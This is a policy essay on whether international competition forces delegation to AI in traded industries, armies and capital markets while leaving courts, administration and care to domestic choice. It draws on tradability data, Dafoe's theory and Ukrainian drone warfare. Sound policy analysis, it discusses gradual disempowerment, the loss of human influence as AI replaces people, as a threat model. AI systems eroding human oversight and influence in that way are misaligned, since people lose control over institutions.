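# Which kinds of delegation to AI are forced by international competition, and which are left to domestic choice

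## The claim and the terms it uses

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle. For example, a benefits clerk now corrects refusal letters written by software instead of writing them, and a lender lets a program judge applications that its employees used to judge. Many people who study the subject expect competition between countries to increase delegation. They argue that a society that keeps people in these roles will lose out to one that replaces them, so each society has to follow the others. If this is true of every kind of delegation, no single country has much control over how far it goes, and only an agreement among rivals could slow it.

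International competition may not force every kind of delegation to AI. A car maker that declines to use AI can lose its customers to a foreign competitor, but it is much less clear what a town loses when a planning office abroad automates. This difference suggests a narrower claim, that competition forces delegation mainly in traded industries, armed forces and capital markets, and that a democracy could choose to keep people in charge of public administration, courts, local services and care because competition does not affect them in the same way. Testing this claim requires care with its terms, because "delegation" covers very different arrangements and "forced" often means no more than "cheaper".

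### Three degrees of delegation

Three degrees are enough for the purpose:

- AI drafts and a person decides. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a system that ranks job applications to help a recruitment team choose whom to interview. Ranking, summarising and recommending all count as drafting here.
- AI decides and a person reviews. A bank's fraud system freezes a customer's account, and an employee then looks at the case and either confirms the freeze or lifts it.
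- AI decides alone. A lender's software approves or rejects a loan application, which is another of the ICO's examples, and nobody at the lender looks at it.

Other scales are finer. Engineers have graded automation since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which proposes its own scheme for rating AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, an approver steps in only when the agent asks for permission in specified risky situations, and an observer can do little but watch. Operators and collaborators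 fit the first degree fairly well, and observers the third. Approvers are harder to place because they review only the cases the system flags. Nobody judges the rest, so an office can officially operate at the second degree while handling most of its cases at the third.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have a lot if its developer lets it do simple, well-defined jobs unsupervised. Better AI therefore does not by itself move a task from AI drafting to AI deciding alone. Somebody has to remove the human reviewer, and the question is whether competition leaves them a choice. Competition might force one degree of autonomy without forcing the next. A firm might have to let AI draft in order to match a rival's costs but still be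 able to keep a person who decides, depending on that person's pay and how much time their review takes.

Public debate often uses the phrase "humans in the loop" without distinguishing between degrees of delegation. Who those humans are and where in the loop they sit was still unsettled, according to Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025). Legal definitions are more exact. Under the United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), uses the term "automated decision-making" only for solely automated decisions that also have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Whether an effect is significant can depend on the person. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated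 decision making guidance* gives the example of a frozen bank account, which may be serious for one customer and trivial for another. Where the effect is significant, the organisation must give the person information about the decision, a chance to make representations and contest it, and a way to obtain human intervention. The law therefore mostly allows AI to decide alone, with human intervention available to those who seek it.

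The classification therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the involvement has to be active, and a "rubber stamp" does not qualify. By that test, an official who approves every recommendation after a glance has not reviewed them, so the decisions belong to the third degree regardless of what is recorded on the form. The classification of the recruitment example is also uncertain. *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, a note for employers by the British law firm Edwin Coe, calls candidate-ranking tools a textbook case of automated decision-making. If the tool filters out applicants before anyone reads their applications, software alone has rejected them, and the recruiter decides only among those who remain.

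The Act applies a looser test to the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. For other organisations, ministers may issue regulations on what does and does not amount to meaningful involvement. The line between reviewing a decision and leaving it to the machine is therefore partly a political choice, and the British Parliament has already drawn it differently for different parts of the state.

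The first degree has a problem too. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes the right to decide from the capacity to process the information that decisions rest on. China's emperors held the right, but their territory was too large for them to read every report. The people who sorted, routed and drafted documents gained lasting power over outcomes, though the emperor's formal position did not change. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports reached the throne first. Niu expects AI to play the same role in a modern office. When approving a polished draft is easier than going back to the underlying record, the person who signs comes to depend on whatever wrote the draft. "In charge" therefore has to mean that a person makes the decision, or can overturn it before it does its damage, and has the time and the material to reach a different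 answer.

### Gradual disempowerment and the incentives of states

Individual errors are one reason to care how much people delegate. A larger one is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), as an alternative to scenarios in which an AI system abruptly takes over. They argue that people steer large institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because institutions cannot function without them. A state that needs its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has to take some account of what they want. If AI supplies the labour, this implicit influence fades, and voting may become easier to ignore. Losses in one area then cause losses in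 others, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. The result could be effectively irreversible, even if nobody intends it and each step, such as a quicker permit or a cheaper translation, is sensible on its own. The argument is based on incentives rather than on a measurement of influence that people have already lost.

Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives for states to adopt AI. The first is geopolitical competition, since a government that holds back may fall behind others in military and economic strength. The second is administrative efficiency, since AI could process cases and run services faster and at lower cost than officials do. The third is enhanced control, because AI gives a government stronger means of watching and steering its own population.

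Only geopolitical competition comes from abroad. Passport backlogs and health budget shortfalls would push a government towards AI even without foreign rivals, and so would the appeal of surveillance. This helps the narrower claim in one respect, because an agreement with rival states could relieve only the pressure those states create. Where efficiency and control drive adoption, a country can resist without waiting for others. But the domestic origin of these pressures is also the main problem for the claim, because efficiency and control bear directly on tax offices, courts and welfare agencies. Control is the more difficult of the two, because the government that would have to restrict the tool also benefits from it.

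### The claim as a set of premises

Four definitions make the claim precise enough to test. An exposed domain is a field of activity in which another country's use of AI can take customers, capital or security from a country that abstains. In a sheltered domain, another country's use of AI causes no such direct loss. Forced adoption is adoption that happens because abstaining would bring a loss the abstainer cannot bear; adoption that is merely cheaper or more convenient does not count. A brake is a law, rule or budget decision that keeps people in a role which AI could take over, or that slows the change. The claim then runs as follows, with the last line as its conclusion:

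1. Foreign competition forces a country to delegate only where another country's delegation takes customers, capital or security from it.
2. This holds for traded industries, armed forces and capital markets.
3. It does not hold for public administration, courts, local services and care.
4. No other pressure on public administration, courts, local services and care is strong enough to override a democratic decision.
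5. So a democracy can keep people in those domains without an international agreement.

Premise 1 defines what it means for international competition to force delegation, and premises 2 and 3 sort the domains by that definition. The sorting is necessarily rough, because a domain can be exposed to foreign competition in some tasks and sheltered in others, and because exposure may force people to use AI for drafting without forcing them to give up the final decision. A few misclassified tasks would not defeat the argument, but a misclassified domain would undermine a large part of it.

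The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Without it, the first three premises establish only that no foreign rival compels a country directly. Pressure can still reach a sheltered domain indirectly, through channels such as the budget, mobile capital or imitation. For example, a country could lose nothing to foreign courts and still be unable to pay its own judges.

"Override" also needs a fairly strict reading. If voters look at the price of a tax office with human staff and decide to automate it, they have removed the brake themselves, and nobody has overridden them. Premise 4 fails only if a majority wants to keep the brake, accepts the resulting loss, and finds that it cannot keep it anyway. In practice the two cases can be hard to separate, since a loss can grow until hardly anyone accepts it, and "a loss the abstainer cannot bear" has no precise threshold. The distinction still matters.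 A democracy that automates its courts because its citizens prefer lower taxes has made a choice, perhaps a bad one, and an international agreement would not obviously have changed it. The conclusion is therefore about what a democracy can do, and it leaves open what one is likely to do.

Even if all its premises hold, the claim could be true and still matter little, because keeping some domains under human control might not preserve much human influence. A country might have people run the courts, benefit offices and care homes while AI runs the factories, the trading floors and a good part of the army. If influence over one system depends on influence over the others, as Kulveit and colleagues hold, the human judges may end up applying rules that people had little part in shaping, on a budget that depends on an economy people no longer direct. Niu's emperors illustrate a different risk,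 that a domain can keep its human staff but lose most of the judgment they used to exercise.

Kulveit and colleagues are the obvious opponents of the claim, because they expect pressure to remove people from government as well as from markets, and expect those who resist to lose out to those who do not. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a theory of why this would happen, in which military and economic competition narrows the paths open to a society. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) challenges premise 4 by describing state institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it even without a foreign rival. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are on the other side, because they regard AI as a normal technology whose spread institutions can slow. Jedlička (2026) is partly on that side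 too. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios assume a fairly uniform rollout and a passive public. Jedlička expects organised resistance, and expects countries to diverge according to their institutions, with the European Union's labour and welfare protections perhaps softening the shock. This supports the claim only in part, because the claim also requires divergence between domains within the same country.

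## What makes a domain exposed to foreign competition

A domain's exposure depends on what a country that abstains from AI can lose to other countries. Customers can buy abroad, and owners of capital can invest abroad. Skilled people can leave for foreign employers, and they are grouped with capital here because both go where the return is higher. A hostile state can also take territory, or win concessions by threatening to, which is the most concrete loss of security.

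A domain is exposed to foreign competition only if doing without AI would mean losing out to foreign competitors, not merely paying more. The two are easy to confuse because a firm feels much the same pressure from domestic competitors as from foreign ones.

### Domestic rivals and foreign rivals

The economist Tyler Cowen proposed a different test in an October 2024 Bloomberg column, excerpted on his blog Marginal Revolution as *The uneven effects of AI on the American economy*. He sorts institutions by how easily they go out of business. A firm that sells programming services has no guaranteed customers, and if its employees do not deliver, another firm replaces it. A state university that teaches badly may lose some students but will probably still be there decades later. A charity can fail at its mission for years before its donors notice. Cowen predicts heavy pressure to adopt AI where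 firms can fail quickly and new ones can enter freely, and little elsewhere. He expects little pressure in significant parts of government, education, health care and the nonprofit sector, which he thinks is enough to hold back adoption across the American economy.

This is a plausible forecast of who adopts first when the government does nothing. It is less useful for working out what a government could prevent, because it treats all rivals alike. Suppose a software exporter and a taxi firm each have costs of 100 per unit sold, and AI cuts a rival's costs to 80.

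The exporter sells to buyers in many countries. If its government bans it from using AI, a foreign rival can still offer those buyers a price near 80. The exporter then loses orders, and no ban by its government can prevent this, because the ban would not apply to the rival or the buyers.

The taxi firm can fail just as quickly. If a competitor across town cuts its costs to 80 and lowers its fares, the firm has to follow or close, so it is under heavy pressure, as Cowen's test indicates. But a nationwide ban stops the competitor too. Every taxi in the country then costs 100 to run, and the firm loses nothing. Foreign taxis that run at 80 don't compete for passengers in its city, and its investors have no new reason to leave, since fares still cover costs. Passengers pay 100 for a ride that could cost 80, and some of them will take the bus instead. Voters may decide that this is too much to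 pay to keep drivers and lift the ban, but foreign competition doesn't force them to.

Some of the cost does reach firms exposed to foreign competition. If taxi fares rise by about 25%, an exporter that spends 1% of its budget on taxis will see its total costs rise by about 0.25%. That is negligible, but a similar price rise would matter for a service that exporters spend much more on, such as freight.

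The two tests also differ in the other direction. Armies almost never go out of business, so by Cowen's test they should adopt AI slowly. But an army that falls behind a foreign one can lose territory, since a low risk of closure protects an institution from pressure by its own customers and donors but not from invasion.

Foreign ownership does not make a domain exposed, because a country's rules about how people work apply to foreign companies operating there. A foreign taxi company that opened in a city would have to follow the same rules as its local competitors. The General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization treaty, distinguishes four ways to trade a service. *The Tradability of Services* (Gervais and Jensen, 2013) gives an example of each: a company sends software over the internet, a holidaymaker travels to a distant resort, a restaurant chain opens a local branch,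 and an academic goes abroad to give a talk. A national rule about how people work covers the branch and the visiting academic, but not the software company or the resort if they are abroad.

A government can shelter a domain that sells only at home by putting tariffs on foreign goods or banning their import, if consumers accept higher prices. *The evolution of tradable and non-tradable employment* (Frocrain and Giraud, 2017) accordingly counts jobs behind high tariffs as sheltered from international competition. A government can't shelter exporters this way, because their customers live under other governments.

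### Measuring tradability without trade data

Tradability, the ease with which people can produce something in one place and sell it in another, determines whether customers can buy elsewhere. Trade statistics give little detail on services. Jensen and Kletzer (2008), in *"Fear" and Offshoring*, count more than 10,000 product categories in the official American figures for goods, but fewer than 30 for services sold between unaffiliated parties. They therefore infer tradability from where production is located within the United States. Seattle's share of the country's aircraft manufacturing jobs is about nine times its share of the population, and its share of software publishing jobs is about 18 times. The city produces more software than its residents use, so it must sell the rest elsewhere. Barbers, by contrast, work wherever people live. Jensen and Kletzer reason that if one American region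 can sell a service to another, it could also sell it to another country.

*Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs* (Jensen and Kletzer, 2010) calculates a Gini coefficient for each industry. The coefficient is zero when an industry's jobs are spread across regions in proportion to demand, and it rises as production concentrates away from its buyers. The paper treats an industry below 0.1 as non-tradable. Software publishing, film production, securities trading, and scientific research and development are well above that threshold. Hospitals, nursing homes, child care, schools, colleges, the justice system and most of public administration are below it. Jensen and Kletzer reported in 2008 that, on this classification, tradable professional services employ 13.7% of all American workers, slightly more than the 12.4% in tradable manufacturing. Education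 and health together add roughly nothing to the tradable total, while tradable jobs in public administration make up about 2% of all employment.

A non-tradable industry can still contain tradable jobs. A retail bank serves local customers, but its programmers could work anywhere, and about 10% of American workers hold a tradable occupation in a non-tradable industry. In 2010, Jensen and Kletzer built a second measure from a government database of what people do at work. They scored each occupation on eleven activities. Handling information and using computers raised the score, while caring for others, dealing with the public and thinking creatively lowered it. In May 2005, the most tradable third of occupations accounted for 27.4% of employment in service occupations, and the least tradable third accounted for 43.8%. Accountants, data entry workers and medical transcriptionists ranked near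 the top, and barbers ranked last. The two measures put only 41% of occupations in exactly matching classes, so the classification of any one occupation is somewhat uncertain.

Gervais and Jensen turned the geographical idea into an estimate of trade costs for 969 American industries, using the 2007 Economic Census. They divided the country into 183 areas and compared what each area's producers earn in an industry (R) with what its buyers spend (E). Their starting point is the industry's share of excess supply:

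share of excess supply = sum over all areas of |R − E| ÷ (2 × the industry's total revenue)

Suppose a country has two regions that each spend 50 on payroll services, but one region's firms earn 90 and the other's earn 10. The gap is 40 in each region, and the share is 80 ÷ 200, or 0.4, so at least 40% of the industry's revenue comes from sales between the regions. Actual values range from 0.06 for dentists' offices to 0.94 for makers of sheer hosiery.

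Production can also concentrate because one region is cheap, or because buyers care little about price, so the raw share alone does not measure trade costs. Gervais and Jensen put wages, productivity and price sensitivity into a model of trade between regions. For each industry, they then find the cost of distance that brings the model closest to the observed share. They class an industry as tradable if this cost is below a cut-off, which they set so that 75% of manufacturing counts as tradable, and they apply the same cut-off to services.

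This method classes 22.4% of the value added it covers as tradable, with 12.7 percentage points in manufacturing and most of the rest in wholesale trade, finance, information and professional services. Only about 12% of value added in services is tradable, but the service sector is so large that including it nearly doubles the tradable part of the economy. The journal version, *The tradability of services* (Gervais and Jensen, 2019), again finds that tradable services are about as large as tradable manufacturing. Tradability also varies within broad sectors. In manufacturing, aircraft makers cluster in a few counties, while ready-mix concrete plants are everywhere. In services, payroll firms operate from about a dozen regions, while tax preparers, who do closely related work, have storefronts all over the country.

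French figures are broadly similar. Frocrain and Giraud estimate that 26.8% of French employment was in the tradable sector in 2013, down from 30% in 1999. They class public administration, education and health care as non-tradable. They also found that sheltered jobs depend on exposed ones. For every 100 tradable jobs that a local labour market gained between 2004 and 2013, it also gained 64 non-tradable ones. A bakery with no foreign competitors, for example, can still lose customers when a local car plant closes.

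All these figures are based on sales within one country, under one legal system and mostly in one language, which biases them in a way that matters for AI policy. Legal services look tradable in the American data, although a lawyer in Ohio cannot easily sell advice on Ohio law to a client in Japan. Frocrain and Giraud report that other researchers reclassified legal services as non-tradable for this reason. The figures can also miss tradable services, because these may be spread out if producers gain nothing by clustering. The armed forces appear among the most concentrated activities because of where the bases are, and the Economic Census leaves out public administration, schools and colleges. The estimates are also old, and AI may make more services tradable.

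Firms in an exposed domain could lose customers to foreign rivals, but they may not lose enough to be forced to adopt AI. How many they lose depends on how readily buyers switch. In Gervais and Jensen's model, the revenue of one seller divided by that of an otherwise equal rival is (own price ÷ rival's price) raised to the power 1 − σ, where σ is the price sensitivity of demand. They estimate σ at about 8.1 for the average manufacturing industry, so a manufacturer that charges 100 would earn about a fifth of what a rival charging 80 earns. For the information industries, which include software, they put σ at about 3, and the same firm would earn nearly two thirds as much as its rival. These estimates are rough, since they come from profit margins, but the contrast is large. If AI lets foreign rivals undercut a car maker by this much, it probably has to adopt AI or leave the market. A software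 firm with a distinctive product may be able to bear the loss, so even an exposed domain can have some room for domestic choice.

### Do countries compete at all?

A more basic objection is that countries do not compete economically in the way this vocabulary suggests. The economist Paul Krugman argued this in the 1990s, when politicians liked to describe the United States and Japan as rival corporations. A corporation that cannot pay its workers and creditors closes, but countries "do not go out of business" (Krugman 1994, *Competitiveness*). Coca-Cola and Pepsi sell almost nothing to each other's workers, so one usually gains at the other's expense, but industrial countries are each other's main customers and suppliers. If Japanese factories become more productive, the main result is higher wages in Japan, and Americans may get better goods for less.

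Krugman used American data to test whether foreign competition was making the country poorer. If it were, Americans would have to sell their exports ever more cheaply, and their purchasing power would grow more slowly than their output. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85% a year and purchasing power per hour by 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, the rates were 0.73% and 0.65%. Living standards had stagnated, but 91% of the slowdown came from weaker productivity growth at home. Exports made up only 10% of the economy.

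This suggests that most of what a country loses by declining AI is the kind of loss the taxi passengers bear. The country misses out on growth, but its rivals do not take the prosperity it already has. Talk of a national "race" exaggerates how much of the economy is at stake.

Krugman explained that a trade balance is a bad measure of a country's success. For example, Mexico ran large surpluses in the 1980s because foreigners had stopped lending to it. A poor reply from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, still pointed to a bad trade balance, along with lost manufacturing jobs and 10% unemployment (ITIF 2011). A better reply is that conditions in export markets can lower a country's living standard even if productivity at home matters more. An essay in The New York Review of Books made this point about foreign trade barriers. Krugman accepts that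 this could happen but argues that the effect was small in practice.

The loss from foreign competition could be larger than in Krugman's data, which come from large economies in decades when no single technology threatened to cut costs in most traded industries at once. Suppose that foreign use of AI pushes down the price of a country's exports by 20%, while the quantity it sells and its import prices do not change. The country loses purchasing power worth 2% of output if exports are 10% of output, and 10% if they are half of output, as in some small trading nations. The larger loss would be like a deep recession that does not end.

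Krugman's argument is also about whole countries, while exposure is a property of individual domains. Software firms in different countries compete rather like Coke and Pepsi, and a country can stay prosperous on average while its software industry disappears. Krugman also explicitly excludes the rivalry between states "for status and power". In war, a state's strength matters only relative to its opponent's, so an opponent's gains bring no benefit comparable to the cheaper imports that soften economic competition.

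### Universities, ports, hospitals and patent offices

Universities are exposed to foreign competition for foreign students, such as a student from Lagos choosing between Manchester and Toronto, and for researchers, who move between countries more than most workers do. They are much less exposed for local students who want to live at home. Geographical measures class colleges as non-tradable because they are spread out much as the population is, and Cowen uses a state university as his example of an institution that rarely closes. But Frocrain and Giraud count tourism as exposed because tourists choose between destinations, which puts jobs in different countries in competition, and the same reasoning applies to foreign students. Exposure forces adoption only if customers want what AI provides, and a student who can leave may dislike having software mark her essays as much as she dislikes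 high fees.

Container handling is exposed to foreign competition when ships can use a port in another country instead, even though the port itself cannot move. Rotterdam and Antwerp serve much of the same hinterland, so a shipping line that finds one too slow or expensive can unload at the other. The only port on an island has no such rival. Customs inspection is harder to classify. The state has a monopoly on it, but if human inspectors hold up cargo for a day longer than software would, some of the cargo will go elsewhere. The state could keep human inspectors and shorten the delay by hiring more of them, at the taxpayer's expense.

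Most hospital patients cannot go abroad for treatment, especially in an emergency. Some expensive care can be provided across borders. Gervais and Jensen mention the Lindbergh operation, in which surgeons in New York used a remote-controlled robot to operate on a patient in France. Hospital staff are more mobile than patients. If AI takes over the paperwork in foreign hospitals, doctors may find jobs there more attractive, although AI could equally reduce the number of doctors those hospitals want. Hospitals therefore face limited direct foreign competition, mainly for skilled staff. When a hospital buys cheap transcription from abroad, the domestic transcription firm loses the business, not the hospital.

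Patent offices face little foreign competition, even though their clients are multinational companies in exposed industries. A patent is valid only in the territory of the office that grants it, so a company that wants protection in Canada needs a Canadian patent, however fast the Korean office works. If Canadian examiners are slow, Canadian and Korean applicants both wait, and a company would not shorten its wait by moving its laboratory to Korea. The one small exception is the preliminary search under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets inventors begin applications in many countries at once. Some applicants can choose which office does this search, so offices compete for the work and its fees.

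The table applies the same test to more domains. It covers only direct losses, not pressure that comes through the budget or through imitation.

| Domain | Customers | Capital | Skilled people | Territory | Direct exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | Buyers at home and abroad can switch | Plants can move over time | Engineers can move | No | High |
| Software for export | Foreign buyers can switch | Highly mobile | Highly mobile | No | High, less for distinctive products |
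| Capital markets | Investors can trade elsewhere | Highly mobile | Traders can move | No | High |
| Armed forces | None | No | Some specialists | Yes | High |
| Ports with a foreign rival nearby | Ships can divert | Some new investment | Little | No | High for cargo handling |
| Universities | Foreign students can go elsewhere | Some research funds | Researchers can move | No | Mixed |
| Hospitals | Few patients travel | Little | Doctors and nurses can move | No | Low to moderate |
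| Taxis under a national rule | Passengers are local | Little | Little | No | Very low |
| Patent office | Applicants need the local patent | No | Little | No | Very low |
| Courts and benefit offices | Most users have no alternative | No | Little | No | Very low |
| Elder care | Most clients are local | Little | Care workers can move | No | Low |

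## Armed forces and intelligence services

The case for forced adoption is strongest in defence, because a country that loses a war may lose the power to decide anything else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) traces the pressure to the lack of any authority above states. A threatened state cannot count on help, so each government builds up its own strength and its rivals do the same, even if none wants to dominate the others. AI could strengthen both a state's army and the economy that pays for it.

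### Dafoe's theory and its time scale

Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, put the argument in general form in 2015 and called it "military–economic adaptationism". It has four steps:

1. A new technology gives societies options they did not have before, and people choose among them for all sorts of reasons.
2. Some choices make a society richer than its rivals, or stronger in war.
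3. Societies that choose differently fall behind. Rivals conquer or sideline some of them, and others copy the stronger societies to avoid the same fate.
4. After enough time, the remaining societies have converged on the choices that win, whether or not their people wanted them.

The theory is meant to hold at large scale and over long periods. Dafoe accepts that a historian who studies one invention closely will find people with competing ideas and several possible outcomes. He expects the effect of competition to show only in the broad pattern. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an earlier version of the position paper by Kulveit and colleagues, summarises the condition as one in which everyone may be free locally to make uncompetitive choices for a time, while the large-scale outcome stays constrained.

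Japan is a good example of both domestic choice and international pressure. Its rulers deliberately limited technology for centuries, until Commodore Perry arrived with American steam warships in 1853 and forced the country to open to trade. Within 15 years the old regime had fallen and Japan was rushing to catch up, as the hosts recount in their introduction to the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. Still, Japan resisted for longer than any AI policy needs to last. Dafoe's theory doesn't specify how long a society can hold out, which presumably depends on how close and how strong its rivals are.

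Dafoe also says in the interview that the system's resistance to a push can be weaker or stronger than the push. He advises people who want to shape history to work where their efforts will last and to avoid "settings where the structure will resist your pressure". Dividing domains into exposed and sheltered ones is an attempt to identify those settings.

### From weapons to the form of the state

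In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe extended the argument from technologies to the internal structure of states. They argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. A technology that looks beneficial may leave people worse off if it makes unequal kinds of state more competitive, because under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory" (quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*). Suppose a state needs a million willing soldiers and has to offer them votes and pensions. A rival that can field machines instead can spend the pension money on more machines, and the first state may then struggle to afford its bargain with its soldiers.

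The possibility that competition selects whole states threatens the narrower claim more seriously than an arms race in drones does. If it does select them, a tax office or a court could matter to national survival even though no foreigner uses it. There are precedents. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, links the economic rationalisation of sovereign territorial states, which included routine administrative work such as standardising weights and measures, with a greater capacity to wage war.

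However, the selection is less uniform than this suggests. *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems* finds that competition produces larger, more centralised states where the state system is dense, but larger, more decentralised empires where it is sparse. Competition speeds up centralisation only if rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule. The paper also questions the familiar idea that war drives states to extract more from their populations, since leaders try to maximise their resources whatever the level of foreign threat. Jedlička cites an objection from the historian Alex Roland, who argued in *War and Technology* (2016) that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them.

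How far military competition affects civilian uses of AI also depends on which technologies win wars. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that the deepest military changes come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, more than from single inventions such as the aircraft carrier. If AI is a general-purpose technology, a country that kept it out of its factories and laboratories would probably weaken its army too. It is less clear that keeping human judges would have the same effect. Their salaries use money that could buy weapons, but employing them does not reduce the supply of steel or electricity.

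### Two centuries of technology adoption

In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Milner and Solstad report the largest statistical test of this kind of pressure. They examine whether countries adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states. They expect faster adoption because evenly matched states are more likely to let a disagreement escalate, whereas a much weaker state backs down.

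They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, from 1820 to 2008 in almost 170 countries. Adoption means the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of track per head. They stopped counting a technology once its leading user began to abandon it, so a country that sent fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived does not look backward. To measure power, they averaged each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. For n states, the concentration of power is then:

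concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. Four states with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score about 0.26. If one state has 70% and the others have 10% each, the score is 0.6. The world's actual score ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

A fall in concentration from 0.28 to 0.24, which is one standard deviation, is associated with a rise in annual growth in adoption from 4.26% to 5.6%. Over ten years, units per person would grow by 72% instead of 52%. The effect is larger than those of civil war, interstate war or a comparable change towards democracy. Concentration alone accounts for about 20% to 50% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption, depending on how Milner and Solstad measure it.

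Milner and Solstad begin their argument for causation with timing. They use Granger tests, which check whether one series' past values improve predictions of another series made from its own past alone. Past changes in concentration helped to predict adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. Milner and Solstad concede that such tests establish an order in time but cannot prove cause and effect. They also recalculated the index without each country's own resources, and again without steel and energy, because using more technology raises both. The link held each time, and it became about 20% stronger when they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a war.

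Sweden's railways show how an outside threat can push a state to adopt a technology it has resisted. Parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years, and private schemes had failed. Large landowners opposed railways, and some opponents warned that they would spread cholera. Everyone had known for years that trains could carry troops, but the Crimean War, which broke out in October 1853, made defence urgent. The Swedes did not initially fear a direct attack, but the European order no longer looked safe. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay for them. A navy colonel planned the main lines with defence in mind. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

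This is good evidence that foreign threats can help a government overcome domestic resistance, but weaker evidence that they force it to adopt a technology. In Milner and Solstad's formal model, a government weighs the security that a technology brings against the political support it would gain or lose at home. More international competition leads the government to back the technology more, but in the equilibrium they study, its position always stays between full obstruction and full support, so domestic opponents keep some influence. The regressions similarly measure how much competition speeds up adoption, which was already growing by more than 4% a year at average levels of competition.

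The twenty technologies are also mostly civilian, so the result does not show that armies adopt technology faster than other institutions. If anything, it suggests that security fears affect adoption well beyond the army, which fits poorly with a claim that the pressure is confined to a few domains. But Milner and Solstad counted physical equipment and left out management practices, so their data do not measure who makes decisions in an office. A country can double its telephones without delegating any decisions to machines. Finally, every country faces the same world index in a given year, so the evidence comes from a single 188-year history in which many other things also changed.

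### Drones, targeting and weapons policy

In Ukraine, competition has changed one military task, steering a drone to its target, within a few years. Both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. One response is software that tracks a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone over the last stretch without a signal. The pilot still selects the target but cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. An army whose drones fail under jamming loses ground, so it is under direct pressure to find some way around the jamming.

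Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it will not suit every mission. Still, enemy jamming forced each army to find a workaround, and handing the final approach to software was only one option.

Targeting support usually leaves the decision with a person, at least formally. The American Maven Smart System, for example, combines satellite images and other data to help staff find and choose targets, and NATO bought a version in 2025. The competitive pressure comes from the number of targets, since an army that finds more in a day than its staff can examine will be tempted to spend less time on each. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called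 Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. If their account is right, the system effectively made many of those decisions. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts examine targets independently.

Official policy leaves room for much more delegation. The 2023 version of the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Jedlička notes that the Chinese state puts vast resources into AI research, partly for military ends. In 2022 China told UN delegates that it would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its definition covers only weapons that have several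 features together, including that nobody can stop them once they start, so a weapon with an off switch would not be banned.

The UN talks have not closed these gaps. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. But Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the expert group that has discussed the subject in Geneva for years works by consensus, so any major military power can block a treaty text. The group's mandate runs to a review conference in November 2026. Many states are willing to restrain everybody, but few of the strongest are willing to go first, as Dafoe's theory would lead one to expect.

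### Who controls the suppliers

Private companies build most of the AI that armed forces want, so a government that delegates to software also delegates to the firm behind it. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a government cannot maximise both the firm's competence and its own control. Loose rules let companies innovate quickly but leave them free to build the wrong things or sell to rivals, while tight rules restrain them but slow them down. Rapid technical change favours loose rules, but strong geopolitical competition favours tight ones because it makes governments less willing to let companies decide on matters of national strategy. If both pressures are strong, Johansen and Kruck expect hard regulation, with strict obligations and penalties. They find that American policy on autonomous weapons has moved in that direction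 after several changes of course.

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fits this account fairly well. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it planned neither and that a supplier should not set limits on lawful operations. When Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The department also labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and Anthropic went to court.

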